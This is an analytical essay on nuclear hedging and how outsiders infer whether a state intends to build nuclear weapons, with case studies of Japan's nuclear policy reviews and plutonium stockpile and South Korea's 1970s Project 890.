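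IAEA safeguards already cover the first two. The others require information about explosives, missiles, military planning and commercial logic. Levite and Dalton also want analysts to compare the evidence as a whole with patterns from known civil and military programs, and to treat what is missing as evidence, along with what is present.

Those who stress that some states are undecided can accept nearly all of this, but the invented country would fail on compatibility and cohesion whether its leaders had ordered a bomb or only wanted to be able to order one. Levite and Dalton say the method can show how close a state is to a weapon, but they do not claim it can distinguish these two cases, and they expect intelligence about leaders' intentions to be less reliable.

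Calling the threshold wilful is also somewhat circular. If no leader stated the intention, an analyst has to infer it largely from the plants, and a country can acquire the same plants without anyone choosing to have the option.

Shaw points out that Narang studied only states that had explored getting the bomb, so his theory doesn't cover the majority that never did, including some that invested heavily in nuclear technology. Without data on those states, we can't estimate how often a settled abstainer would look like a hedger. The invented example assumed this rate was 5 percent, the share of abstainers with surplus uranium. If the real figure were 30 percent, surplus uranium would be much weaker evidence even of hedging.

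### Capability before intent

Leaders can decide in an afternoon to build a bomb, and they can tell only a few people, but they can't acquire an enrichment industry that quickly or secretly. Fuhrmann reports that eighteen countries have tried to develop gas centrifuges and only seven have succeeded. Those seven took an average of ten years to get a first demonstration plant working and fifteen to produce a large one. Tracking capability therefore gives years of warning, while waiting for evidence of a decision may give none. Tracking capability also works when leaders haven't decided whether to build a bomb, so the undecided hedger causes it no special difficulty.

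The ability to build nuclear weapons can also change how other countries behave before a state decides to build any. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked. Whether it did so, he said, "depends least of all on Yugoslavia." Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing facility, but no bomb. Fuhrmann calls this strategy latent nuclear deterrence. He uses "latent" more broadly than Levite and Dalton do, for states that could build a bomb but have not, including hedgers. He describes three ways the strategy can work.

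In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build nuclear weapons if a rival does something it wants to prevent. Gamal Abdel Nasser did this in 1961 when he said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a bomb during a war and then use it. The threat works only if the attacker thinks the war would last long enough for the state to build the bomb.

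In deterrence by doubt, the rival can't rule out that the state already has a bomb. Before the 1991 Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, feared that Iraq might have one. Iraq had begun a crash program in August 1990 that aimed for a first weapon by April 1991, but the coalition launched its ground war in February and won in four days. Schwarzkopf's fear may have made the coalition more careful, but it did not prevent the attack.

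Most strategists who have considered latent deterrence are sceptical of it. Colin Gray called the idea "appallingly poor." Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded from historical data that latency alone "provides few security benefits." Fuhrmann thinks latent deterrence works under some conditions, but he concedes that the punishment comes late, so an attacker may win first or give it less weight. The threat can be hard to believe because building and using a bomb would harm the state making the threat. The program may also invite an attack. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered preventive strikes on an adversary's nuclear plants.

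Fuhrmann argues that to overcome these problems, a state needs an enrichment or reprocessing capability that its rivals know about, and it must be defending something that matters a great deal to it. If it is threatening to build a bomb, it also needs to show restraint. This last condition makes it difficult to leave intent out, because a threat to build deters a rival only if the rival believes the state will not build anyway.

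Fuhrmann distinguishes restrained programs from unrestrained ones, in which leaders have firmly decided to arm. The two programs could have identical centrifuges, but he expects them to have different effects. For example, other governments would have more reason to attack the unrestrained program because they would see a bomb as inevitable.

He thinks states can show restraint by complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and by avoiding test sites and explosives work that has no civil use. Another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, is more pessimistic. He argues that once a state can produce fissile material and turn it into a weapon, others come to see a bomb as inevitable, and reassurance stops working.

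A comparison between Belgium and Argentina in the early 1980s supports the same conclusion. Fuhrmann judges that if both had raced to build a bomb, Belgium might well have finished first. Yet other governments worried about Argentina, not Belgium. Argentina had an active program to produce fissile material, while Belgium's reprocessing plant had closed in 1974. Foreign governments noticed the activity that looked like a sign of interest in a bomb, even though the two countries would have needed a similar amount of time to build one.

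Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, doubts that latency is a very useful category. He agrees that it has some effect and thinks Iran's closeness to a weapon made President Biden more cautious. But he calls the concept slippery, because it comes in degrees and almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a bomb if it really wanted to.

Ford traces this point to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an early American plan for the international control of atomic energy. The report accepted that a country could seize the nuclear plants on its own soil, and relied on the prospect that other countries would then do the same to deter it. Ford concludes that other states have to deter a country from building weapons, since technical barriers alone won't stop it. The political scientist Scott Sagan had already reached a similar conclusion about measuring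 latency. Shaw quotes him as calling any general measure of it "likely to be a chimera."

If almost every advanced country has the capability, a list of capable states is far too long to be a list of threats, and Ford does not use it as one. He worries little about Germany's share in a uranium enrichment consortium and a great deal about Iran, partly because Iran is closer to a weapon and partly because of how its government behaves. He thinks preventing proliferation now depends mainly on influencing governments' decisions, so it is important to know whether a government has made one.

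Governments that have promised to act on capability have also hesitated to do so. In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named 20 percent enrichment by Iran as a red line. Iran went well past that level, but Israel did not attack until mid-2025, and then, according to Levite and Dalton, only after apparently concluding that Iran was moving beyond the nuclear threshold.

Those who put capability first are nevertheless right that when a hedging state is near the weapons threshold, a government that waits for proof of a decision to build may learn of it too late to respond.

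### Where the views part

One disagreement is over whether past hedgers had decided to build weapons without outsiders noticing. If they had, archives and defectors should eventually reveal the orders and budgets that followed. If the leaders were undecided, the records should instead show studies, contingency plans and postponed meetings.

A government's final actions don't settle what it intended. Levite and Dalton give three possible reasons why so few states have stayed at the threshold: protection or pressure from a great power, a judgment that the costs outweighed the benefits, and opposition at home. Any of these could have stopped a leader who had ordered a bomb or one who had never decided whether to build one.

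Another disagreement is whether any indicator separates undecided states from decided ones. The best candidate is manufacturing the fissile core and other parts of a bomb, and Levite and Dalton suggest that a state that does this has already passed the threshold. Even this indicator is somewhat ambiguous. Pakistan reportedly began to manufacture weapons in the early 1990s but kept the cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart. A hidden-decision theorist would call that a decision to build, and it was one under the definition used here, but Pakistan's leaders could still have called it restraint.

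The larger difficulty is timing, because a state may finish its weapon cores only days or hours before it has a weapon. Nobody has shown that any indicator is both early and decisive. Suspicious analysts therefore treat the early signs as enough, while analysts who put capability first stop looking for a decisive early indicator.

The three views also differ on whether an undecided state is less dangerous than one that has decided to build a bomb. There are good reasons to think it is. Shaw reports that Narang recommends delaying a program and dividing the domestic consensus behind it. Both policies are more likely to work where leaders have not decided to build a bomb, and in Shaw's reading, the main finding of a generation of research is that nothing stops a state determined to get one.

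But an undecided state can decide quickly under threat. Fuhrmann notes that governments have often begun weapons programs soon after facing a serious international threat. Mao Zedong pushed hard for a bomb after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, and India's prime minister reluctantly accepted a nuclear explosives project after a border war with China and China's first nuclear test.

Fear does not always have this effect. During the Falklands War in 1982, staff at the US National Security Council warned that a humiliating defeat would make an Argentine nuclear weapons capability "virtually guaranteed." Argentina lost the war, never built a bomb and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty thirteen years later. The staff knew about Argentina's nuclear work and foresaw its defeat, but they were wrong about what its leaders would then choose.

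## Japan: repeated studies without an order to build

Japanese governments have studied nuclear weapons several times since the 1960s. None of the studies that have come to light recommended building them, and nobody has found an order to build them, but some officials wrote that Japan should keep the ability to do so. The record has gaps, because most of it comes from leaks to newspapers and from papers that researchers persuaded the government to release. It is still full enough to compare what Japan's leaders were deciding with what foreigners could see of its nuclear plants and rockets.

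### Sato's change of course

*Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff, 2013) reports that Nobusuke Kishi, prime minister in the late 1950s, thought Japan needed nuclear weapons to have influence in the world. In 1957 he told the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which advises the government on law, to declare that Japan's constitution, though it renounces war, allowed nuclear weapons for self-defense. In 1959 the Foreign Ministry warned against ruling them out. These steps kept the option legal without starting a weapons program.

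China's first nuclear test, in 1964, made the question more urgent. Eisaku Sato, who became prime minister soon afterwards, at first favored a Japanese bomb, and in 1964 and 1965 he reminded the Americans that Japan could make one if necessary. In 1965 he asked Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, to pledge American nuclear weapons against China if war came. McNamara and President Lyndon Johnson gave him that assurance. In December 1967 Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. A year later he made the principles part of a wider policy that also relied on American nuclear weapons for protection, and in 1970 Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

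Sato privately called the three principles "nonsense", but there is no sign that his government acted on the remark, and it did sign the treaty. The remark is therefore weak evidence that the principles were a cover for his real intention. Scholars also disagree about his earlier enthusiasm for a bomb. Some think he talked about one mainly to get a promise of protection from Washington, much as Sweden and Italy gained from their own weapons work, while others are less sure. A spy who accurately reported Sato's conversations in 1965 would have told his agency that the prime minister wanted a bomb, yet within five years Sato had signed a treaty against having one.

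### What the studies concluded

The Japanese government reviewed its nuclear policy several times after the Chinese test, according to a Wilson Center blog post on newly released Japanese documents. Soon after Sato publicly renounced the bomb, four university academics were secretly studying for the Cabinet Research Office whether Japan could make one. *Japan and America's Nuclear Posture*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, includes the Japanese text of their work and a confidential 1995 study.

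| Study | Who commissioned it | Main conclusion | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports, 1968 and 1970 | Cabinet Research Office | Japan could build a few bombs without difficulty, but doing so would be politically unwise | Secret at first; Yuri Kase described them to English readers in 2001 |
| Policy paper, 1969 | Foreign Ministry, for its own use | Japan should keep the potential to produce nuclear weapons, whether or not it joined the treaty | The *Mainichi* newspaper reported it in 1994 |
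| Study of nuclear options, 1995 | Defense Agency, forerunner of the Defense Ministry | Japan should not build its own nuclear weapons | Confidential; the Union of Concerned Scientists published the full text |
| Technical study, 2006 | The government | Trial production of a miniaturized warhead would take at least three to five years | The *Sankei* newspaper reported it in December 2006 |

The 1968 and 1970 reports separate whether Japan could build a bomb from whether it should, two questions that foreign observers often merge. The academics judged that Japan could build one but advised against it on other grounds. Some writers have used the 1968 report to argue that Sato's government meant to preserve a weapons capability. Akira Kurosaki has reexamined the report and questions that argument. A government that has already renounced a weapon might still want to know how hard it would be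 to make, if only to judge whether its neighbors will believe the renunciation.

The 1969 Foreign Ministry paper is better evidence of a deliberate reserve. It plainly endorses hedging, stating that "we will keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons" and that Japan should prevent interference with this. Samuels and Schoff call it an important policy study, but they do not report that a cabinet adopted it. The paper shows that a group of officials wanted the option, but not whether anyone with the power to do so ever ordered the country to maintain it.

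In a 1971 memo, Takuya Kubo, who headed the Defense Agency's defense bureau, saw little military use in Japanese nuclear weapons. Japan was small and crowded and would lose more than it gained in a nuclear exchange, and enemies were unlikely to believe it would use the weapons. But he wanted Japan to be able to develop "considerable nuclear armament capability at any time", so that the United States would worry about proliferation and keep protecting Japan. This hedge was aimed at an ally, and it could succeed only if the Americans believed that Japan might one day build a bomb, even though Kubo thought it shouldn't.

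The 1995 study included a chapter on whether nuclear weapons were a meaningful choice for Japan. That year the treaty's members debated whether to extend it indefinitely, and the Japanese government supported the extension. The question returned in 2006 after North Korea's first nuclear test. The feasibility study that *Sankei* reported gave an estimate of three to five years, much longer than the "matter of months" that Levite and Dalton give for Japan. The longer estimate may be for a small warhead that fits on a missile, and the shorter one for a crude first device, which is easier to make.

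### What foreigners can see

A foreign analyst who had seen none of these papers would have had plenty of reason to be suspicious. In *Japan's Plutonium Program* (1996), Kitamura described Japan as the only state without nuclear weapons operating both enrichment and reprocessing plants. Samuels and Schoff cite official figures showing that Japan had 44.3 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2011, with 9.3 tonnes in Japan and 35 tonnes at reprocessing plants in France and Britain. At the 8 kilograms per weapon that inspectors assume, the plutonium inside Japan would be enough for more than 1,100 bombs.

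Japan's plutonium is reactor-grade, which is harder to use in a weapon, although the US Department of Energy reports that it can make reliable weapons. Samuels and Schoff think Japan would be more likely to use highly enriched uranium from its centrifuge plant at Rokkasho, in northern Honshu.

Japan's main rocket, the H-II, burns liquid fuel and would make a poor missile. But Japan had worked since 1956 on solid-fuel rockets, which make better missiles, and by 1989 this work had led to the M-V, which could carry 1.8 tonnes. When the government stopped the M-V in 2006 to save money, some members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, objected because they thought the rocket might have military uses. A smaller solid-fuel rocket, the Epsilon, followed.

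Leading politicians have themselves described Japan as able to build nuclear weapons. In 2002 the prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, publicly called it significant that Japan could have nuclear weapons but did not. After the Fukushima reactor disaster of 2011 threatened to end nuclear power in Japan, the defense minister, Satoshi Morimoto, argued that Japan must preserve the industry as the basis of a "latent deterrent". Shigeru Ishiba, a former defense minister who later became prime minister, wanted to keep the reactors because they would let Japan make a warhead quickly.

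Of the five usual signs of intent, Japan shows surplus material and suggestive statements, but little of the other three. It signed up to the Additional Protocol's wider inspections in 1998. Its researchers have skills that a bomb designer would want, such as shaping explosives and studying how metals behave under shock, but they present their work at international conferences and it has many civil uses. Samuels and Schoff describe a wide gulf between Japan's scientists and its defense planners. They also write that the country lacks experience in designing warheads, a system for commanding nuclear forces, and anywhere to test safely. Published estimates of how long Japan would need to build nuclear weapons range from under six months to at least a decade, partly because some are for a single bomb and others are for an arsenal that could survive an attack.

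### Why the plutonium piled up

Japan has a civil reason for separating plutonium. It has few energy resources of its own, and from the 1950s its planners hoped to extract plutonium from spent fuel and burn it in fast breeder reactors, which are meant to produce more fissile material than they use. The breeders mostly failed to run, and the plutonium accumulated while the government waited for them.

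This explains why Japan began but not why it continued. Jacques Hymans (2011), in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation*, gives a reason unrelated to weapons. Japan's provincial governors can block nuclear plants, and they have refused to let anyone store nuclear waste permanently in their provinces. They tolerate spent fuel at the power stations because it is officially waiting to be reprocessed. If the government gave up reprocessing, the spent fuel would become waste with nowhere to go, and the reactors might have to close.

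The power companies therefore continue with a scheme whose economics they have doubted since the 1970s. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry also has an interest in continuing it. When a few of its officials suggested in the early 2000s that the plutonium plan was a waste of money, their superiors silenced them. In 2005 the ministry pushed the Diet to create a fund of 12.7 trillion yen for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which households pay for through their electricity bills. By 2011 the plant's owners had postponed its opening eighteen times.

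Hymans also points out that power companies, not the Japanese state, own most of Japan's plutonium. Private companies have been able to own it since 1968. He calculated that at the end of 2009 the state owned only about 2 tonnes of the plutonium inside Japan. That would still be enough for some 250 bombs. But even this plutonium belongs to an agency whose nine directors then included three from the power companies and one from the trade ministry, so a prime minister could not simply take it.

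### Six people who can say no

The waste problem is one case of a broader argument. Hymans thinks a state's chance of deciding to build a bomb depends partly on its number of "veto players", the people or organizations that must all agree before a major policy can change. Having more of them makes any large change harder, even one that the top leaders want.

Japan's nuclear program was first designed with only one veto player. Yasuhiro Nakasone, a conservative politician who had seen the mushroom cloud over Hiroshima from another island, guided much of the early legislation in 1954 and 1955. He put nuclear research under the prime minister, and Hymans thinks he wanted a future prime minister to be able to turn it quickly to military use. Matsutaro Shoriki, a newspaper owner who became the first head of the Atomic Energy Commission, soon brought in private industry as a full partner. The commission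 then became independent of the prime minister. The trade ministry gained power over reactor licenses in 1978, after a nuclear-powered ship leaked radiation. By the mid-1990s the governors could stop new plants, and in the 2000s the power companies and the equipment manufacturers began to act separately. Hymans counts six veto players by 2011, including the prime minister.

Hiromi Arisawa, one of the commission's original members, told the *Asahi* newspaper when he retired in 1972 that people had repeatedly pressed the commission to allow basic research on making an atomic bomb, and that he had always refused. Samuels and Schoff quote the interview as evidence that Japan wanted to keep a weapons option. It is fair evidence of both that desire and a veto, since somebody in or near the government wanted to start weapons research and somebody else could stop it.

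Nakasone's career is also useful evidence. He had long been interested in a weapons option and was a strong prime minister from 1982 to 1987, yet he made no significant attempt to change nuclear policy. Veto players can also block moves away from nuclear power. In July 2011, four months after the Fukushima disaster began, Prime Minister Naoto Kan called for Japan to give up nuclear power, and the other players blocked the proposal within hours.

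Hymans concludes that Japan's plutonium policy results from inertia and that foreigners have mistaken it for a hedge. He expects Japan to find it very hard to build a bomb, and nearly as hard to stop making plutonium. If he is right, observers would get a long warning, because so many organizations would have to argue about a weapons program before it began.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, most of these vetoes were won in disputes over power stations, and it isn't clear how well they would hold in a war scare. Hymans himself says the Diet could override a governor by passing a law. He replies that the policy survived North Korea's nuclear tests and Fukushima, but Japan kept American protection through both, and losing it is the event most likely to make its leaders reconsider. Second, inertia explains why the plants stay open, but it doesn't show that nobody values them for weapons,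 and Morimoto said that he did.

### A hedge, or a decision not to build?

Samuels and Schoff argue that Japan has hedged deliberately since the 1950s by repeatedly asking Washington to confirm its protection and by maintaining the basis for its own weapons program. Narang similarly classes Japan as an insurance hedger. Hughes (2007) rejects the word "hedging" but writes that the door to Japanese nuclear weapons "remains ajar" because a government could overcome the formal barriers.

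Both main accounts predict that Japan will keep separating plutonium, so its having done so doesn't favor either one. Samuels and Schoff themselves note that the stockpile far exceeds what any plausible weapons program would need. A government that wanted only a reserve could have stopped at a small fraction of it, and probably wouldn't have left four-fifths of the total in Europe, where it would be useless in an emergency. A government trying to preserve a missile option would also be unlikely to cancel the M-V to save money. These facts fit Hymans better. The 1969 paper and Kubo's memo fit Samuels and Schoff better, but they show what some officials wanted around 1970, and neither proves that the plants were built or kept for that purpose.

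The two accounts agree that Japan's leaders have not ordered a bomb, which is the most important point for judging intent. They differ over whether Japan's remaining ability to build one is a policy or a leftover. "Undecided" reasonably describes Japan from Kishi's time until Sato's announcement, and perhaps until 1970. Since then "decided against, with a reserve" fits better. The government asked whether to build, received advice against it, publicly renounced the bomb and accepted a treaty obligation. It has reopened the question after serious shocks, which a government whose position was completely settled would not need to do, but it has reached the same answer each time.

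The reserve is not a conditional plan either. No known document names an event after which Japan would build nuclear weapons, or gives anyone the job of declaring that it has happened. A future cabinet that lost American protection would have to decide from scratch whether to build them.

Japan is therefore closer to a settled abstainer than to an undecided hedger, but it has more surplus plutonium than any hedger would want. One country isn't enough to estimate a rate, but Japan's case suggests that the 5 percent assumed in the invented example may be too low for rich states with large nuclear industries.

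### The Takaichi government's review

The three non-nuclear principles came under review after Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in late 2025. In a 2024 book, she wrote that Japan should keep its bans on possessing and making nuclear weapons. But she thought a strict ban on bringing them into the country was unrealistic when Japan expected American nuclear protection, the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported in August 2026. In November 2025, Nihon Hidankyo, the main organization of atomic bomb survivors, joined unions and political groups in a protest outside the Diet.

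Takaichi's coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, called in June 2026 for a "realistic review" of the ban on the entry of nuclear weapons. From July the defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said repeatedly that the country should discuss nuclear policy without taboos. Nobukatsu Kanehara, a former senior official, went further and argued for port calls by nuclear-armed ships, according to The Japan Times's *Japan port call by a nuclear-armed ship would help deter China* (2026). At Hiroshima on August 6, Takaichi said that her government firmly upheld the non-nuclear principles as policy, but she would not say whether it might revise them, according to Jiji Press's *Le Japon maintient sa doctrine non nucléaire* (2026). In October she told the Diet that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear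 principles* (2026).

By November the government was considering keeping all three principles but allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The exception was modeled on a 2010 statement by Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister. He said that if Japan could not be kept safe without a temporary port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide, stake its political future on the decision and explain it to the public. For decades earlier governments had quietly ignored the possibility that American ships and aircraft were bringing such weapons in, so the exception would partly put an old practice into writing.

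Officials were also considering removing a reference to the principles from Japan's rules on arms exports. A former minister in the ruling party warned that the reaction at home and abroad could do more harm than the change would do good (UA.News, *Japan considers changing non-nuclear reference in arms transfer rules*, 2026). As of late November, the government had not announced a final decision on either proposal. It planned to adopt the revised security documents by the end of December.

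Neighboring states have treated the review as a sign of a hidden decision. *Pyongyang: Japan is moving toward its own nuclear arsenal* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, quotes North Korea's state news agency as saying that "Japan is trying to become a nuclear-armed state." Sun's *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording* (2026), in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes an expert who called the talk of wording "an attempt to conceal its true intent". But the exception would let American weapons in, and a government that wants this is relying on American protection, as Sato did. Easier access to an ally's weapons also weakens a country's case for building its own.

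A proposal for nuclear-powered submarines bears more directly on a Japanese weapons option. In October Takaichi promised the Diet "concrete and realistic" consideration of them, and Koizumi supported the idea in November, according to Xinhua's *Japan defense chief renews calls for debate on reviewing non-nuclear principles* (2026). The submarines would give Japan a military use for nuclear fuel, possibly outside ordinary safeguards. Samuels and Schoff had written that Japan might need them if it ever wanted nuclear missiles at sea. But a navy can want nuclear propulsion for its own sake, as Brazil's does, so building them would make Japan's intentions harder to infer without showing that it had made a decision about weapons. A proposal to drop either the ban on possessing nuclear weapons or the ban on making them would be much stronger evidence, but according to reports on the review, the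 government intends to keep both.

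## South Korea: a stopped weapons program and an option kept open

South Korea went further toward a bomb than Japan has. In the 1970s its president, Park Chung-hee, secretly authorized work on a nuclear warhead, and the United States found out and pressed him to stop. Since 2023 South Korean politicians have publicly argued for the ability to build nuclear weapons, but nobody has shown that a program exists. Analysts can therefore test the usual signs of intent against both a secret weapons project and public calls for the ability to build a bomb.

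### Project 890

Park, a general who had ruled since the early 1960s, gradually lost faith in American protection. Washington reacted cautiously when North Korean commandos raided his residence, the Blue House, in 1968. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea over his objections, and the next year it opened talks with China without consulting him.

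*Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) reconstructs what followed largely from a June 1978 CIA study that the agency declassified in 2005. South Korean records of Park's decisions may not exist, according to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified American documents. Historians therefore know Park's intentions mainly from foreign officials who were trying to work them out and from later interviews with his subordinates.

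According to the CIA, cabinet-level talk of nuclear weapons began as early as 1969. From 1972 one physicist, helped by an explosives technician, worked on a weapon design at the Agency for Defense Development, the defense ministry's research arm. In late 1974 Park decided alone to start a full program, after a briefing that gave few specifics, and in December he authorized the warhead design.

Three teams worked under the code name Project 890, on missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. The nuclear team had about fifty scientists and technicians. The CIA judged that it "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence" and apparently made little progress. The missile team, which had more than 250 people by mid-1976, was rebuilding the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile, to hit ground targets 350 kilometers away.

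South Korea had no plutonium, so the project depended on buying the means to make it. Officials negotiated with Canada for a research reactor of the type that had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test, with Belgium for a plant to make plutonium fuel, and with France for a reprocessing plant. Yong-Sup Han (2020), in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, identifies the French supplier as Saint-Gobain.

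According to the CIA, planners at the Blue House saw the Belgian and French plants as a necessary part of a covert military program. But planners at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, the state's civil nuclear laboratory, wanted reprocessing mainly for electricity. They hoped for a commercial plant by 1982–85 and breeder reactors a few years later, much as Japan did. A foreign analyst who interviewed only the institute's engineers could have been reassured by honest answers.

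### What Washington knew

American diplomats became suspicious before Park had authorized the full program. In July 1974 the embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior defense planners wanted to be able to produce nuclear weapons eventually. Its evidence was limited to some conversations with diplomats, a newspaper editorial, and an official's remark that the defense ministry and the Korean intelligence service opposed ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American staff at the IAEA shared the concern and called South Korea a "fence straddler", which was a fair description at the time.

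U.S. assessments became firmer that autumn. In November, aides to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reported that Park had told Korean journalists he had directed scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. The embassy then collected its evidence and found a "strong presumption" that the government had decided on the "initial phases" of a weapons program. The State Department went further in a memo published by the National Security Archive, writing that South Korea "has launched an ambitious nuclear weapons program".

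Other American officials thought Park's plans were conditional. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, sent to Kissinger by the two White House staff members in 1975, said that whether South Korea used its nuclear option would depend on American security guarantees. An options paper, also published by the National Security Archive, mentioned only an interest in the "eventual pursuit" of a weapons option. Officials in one government, working from much the same intelligence, thus described a program under way, a conditional plan and an eventual interest.

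Estimates of South Korea's capability also varied. Kissinger's aides thought it could have a bomb by 1980 if it violated safeguards. In January 1975 the intelligence agencies considered a slower route in the CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975, released with redactions in 2024). South Korea might escape inspection by copying a Canadian power reactor, but the copy would not be ready until 1987, and the analysts doubted that the country could produce a device in less than ten years. By March the State Department was telling the embassy in Seoul that the study had concluded South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles within ten years. The analysts' ten-year minimum seems to have become a maximum, though the redactions leave some doubt about the study's exact wording.

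The same analysts explained why South Korea's spending would reveal little. A small program might cost about $200 million over a decade, while the country planned to spend about $1 billion on defense in 1975 alone. A larger program would cost close to $1 billion, but much of the equipment would also help generate electricity, and only a relatively small part would be useful only for making explosives.

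### Ratification and retreat

South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, years after signing it. Canadian diplomats told the Americans that Park had agreed "largely because of Canadian pressure" over the sale of a power reactor. Park ratified four months after authorizing the warhead design, in the year the weapons laboratory's influence peaked, so ratification may not have signaled the restraint that analysts usually infer from it. Burr suggests that Park may have meant to develop a weapons capability covertly, stopping short of the final steps, or to bluff his way past the inspectors.

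In June Park told *The Washington Post* that if the American nuclear umbrella were removed, "we have to start developing our nuclear capability to save ourselves". Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, report that the interview shook the White House. Park may have been sincere if he meant that he would build finished weapons only if the United States abandoned him, but he falsely implied that development had not begun, when his scientists had already started.

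The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, had advised Washington to be direct and firm and to avoid "pussy-footing". In September he asked South Korea to cancel the French plant. Lho Shin-yong, the acting foreign minister, refused. He said the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same thing without even joining the treaty. Japan had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it. In October the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to produce weapons material. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, replied that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous running, enough for about three bombs of the Nagasaki type. The ambassador conceded the point was "devastating".

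Canada and the United States used their financing of South Korea's power reactors as leverage. A French official had already said that France would not object to cancelling the French plant if Saint-Gobain recovered its costs. In a cable of January 5, 1976, the American embassy in Seoul judged that Washington could discourage the program without inflicting a "humiliating loss of face and prestige" on Park (American Embassy Seoul 1976). Park gave up the plant that month.

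*Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) reports that South Korean foreign ministry files, which the government opened in 2008, date the end of the weapons plan to early 1976. The CIA dated the suspension of Project 890 to December 1976, eleven months later. The difference matters for inferring intent because, during those months, South Korea had already cancelled the purchase that worried foreigners most, but its warhead designers were still at work.

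### A bomb or a bargaining counter

Historians disagree about what Park wanted. Choi and Lee describe one group, including Choi in earlier work, that stresses Seoul's use of the program as leverage. In this account, the Blue House had signaled that it would give up the program before officially doing so, and held out to see what Washington would offer. Choi and Lee add that the South Korean government worked closely with France's atomic energy commission to get as much as it could from the Americans before stopping. Other historians describe a frightened government that wanted a deterrent and stopped when the Americans reassured or threatened it.

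Park's secrecy is evidence against the program having been a bargaining chip from the start, since a bargaining chip works only if the other side knows about it. His engineers and staff were trying to acquire a nuclear capability and keep it. His missile engineers decided against using American technology to modify a radar because it would "run too high a risk of exposing the program". Blue House staff noted that American military aid kept flowing to Israel despite suspicions about its nuclear work, and concluded that Washington would eventually tolerate a South Korean capability too.

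However, Park reportedly told journalists about his order to build bombs, and he raised the subject in an American newspaper during the dispute over the French plant. Hayes and Moon think he first wanted the option for its military value and later used the effort to influence American policy. Their reading fits the dates best, because the evidence of leverage comes mostly from after the Americans had found the program. Historians who study the negotiations naturally see more of this evidence than those who study the laboratories.

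Historians also disagree about why Park stopped. Kwanghoon Han argues in *The Failed Plan* (2023) that those who credit American security promises have shown only that the promises and the retreat came at about the same time. He thinks Washington succeeded by offering help with nuclear power in forms that could not produce a bomb. The CIA also mentioned the weapons laboratory's poor performance and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb.

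Neither side in the first dispute has shown that Park decided to produce weapons. The CIA concluded in 1978 that in late 1974 he had chosen only to acquire the capacity, as a "precautionary measure carrying a tolerable level of risk". If so, Park was an undecided hedger even while a team was designing a warhead for him. This is a problem for the earlier test of a decision to build, because Project 890 had an order from the head of state, a named organization, a staff of hundreds and, if the journalists' story is true, a deadline.

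The project included no preparation for owning nuclear weapons. Nobody had written a study of the arguments for and against developing, deploying and using them, and the CIA found that Seoul had not considered who would control them. A government that wanted only the option might well leave these questions for later, but so might a badly run weapons program, and the CIA called this one's planning "erratic, even haphazard". There is strong evidence that Park secretly ordered weapons development, but it is less clear whether he had decided to go through with it.

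### What was left of the program

Park's doubts returned when Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 and within a week ordered a plan to withdraw American nuclear weapons from South Korea. In May, South Korean officials and newspapers began to talk about acquiring a nuclear option. The CIA read this as an attempt to reassure the public and pressure Carter, and it found no evidence that the government was debating whether to build a bomb.

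Missile work resumed in September 1977. The warhead designers had moved to research on conventional explosives, which would still be useful if the nuclear program restarted. By June 1978 the CIA found no sign that South Korea was designing or building a weapon, trying to acquire enrichment or reprocessing capabilities, or stockpiling fissile material. Its analysts wrote that the remaining research "keeps Seoul's options open without translating into any kind of commitment to nuclear weapons". They also noted that some important members of the leadership did not support even this.

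South Korea had bought laser equipment that suggested it was starting a small program to enrich uranium with lasers. It had shown no interest in the usual methods of making reactor fuel, so the laser program might have been meant for nuclear weapons.

Park was assassinated in October 1979. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who took power in 1980, badly wanted recognition from the Reagan administration. He scrapped what remained of the weapons and missile programs and in 1981 cut back the nuclear research institute.

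### Experiments without a known order

A year later, scientists at that institute extracted a tiny amount of plutonium, commonly reported as several milligrams, without telling the IAEA. In 2000, scientists there used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to as much as 77 percent. South Korea disclosed both experiments in 2004, twenty-two years after the first. The government said the scientists had done the laser work without its knowledge.

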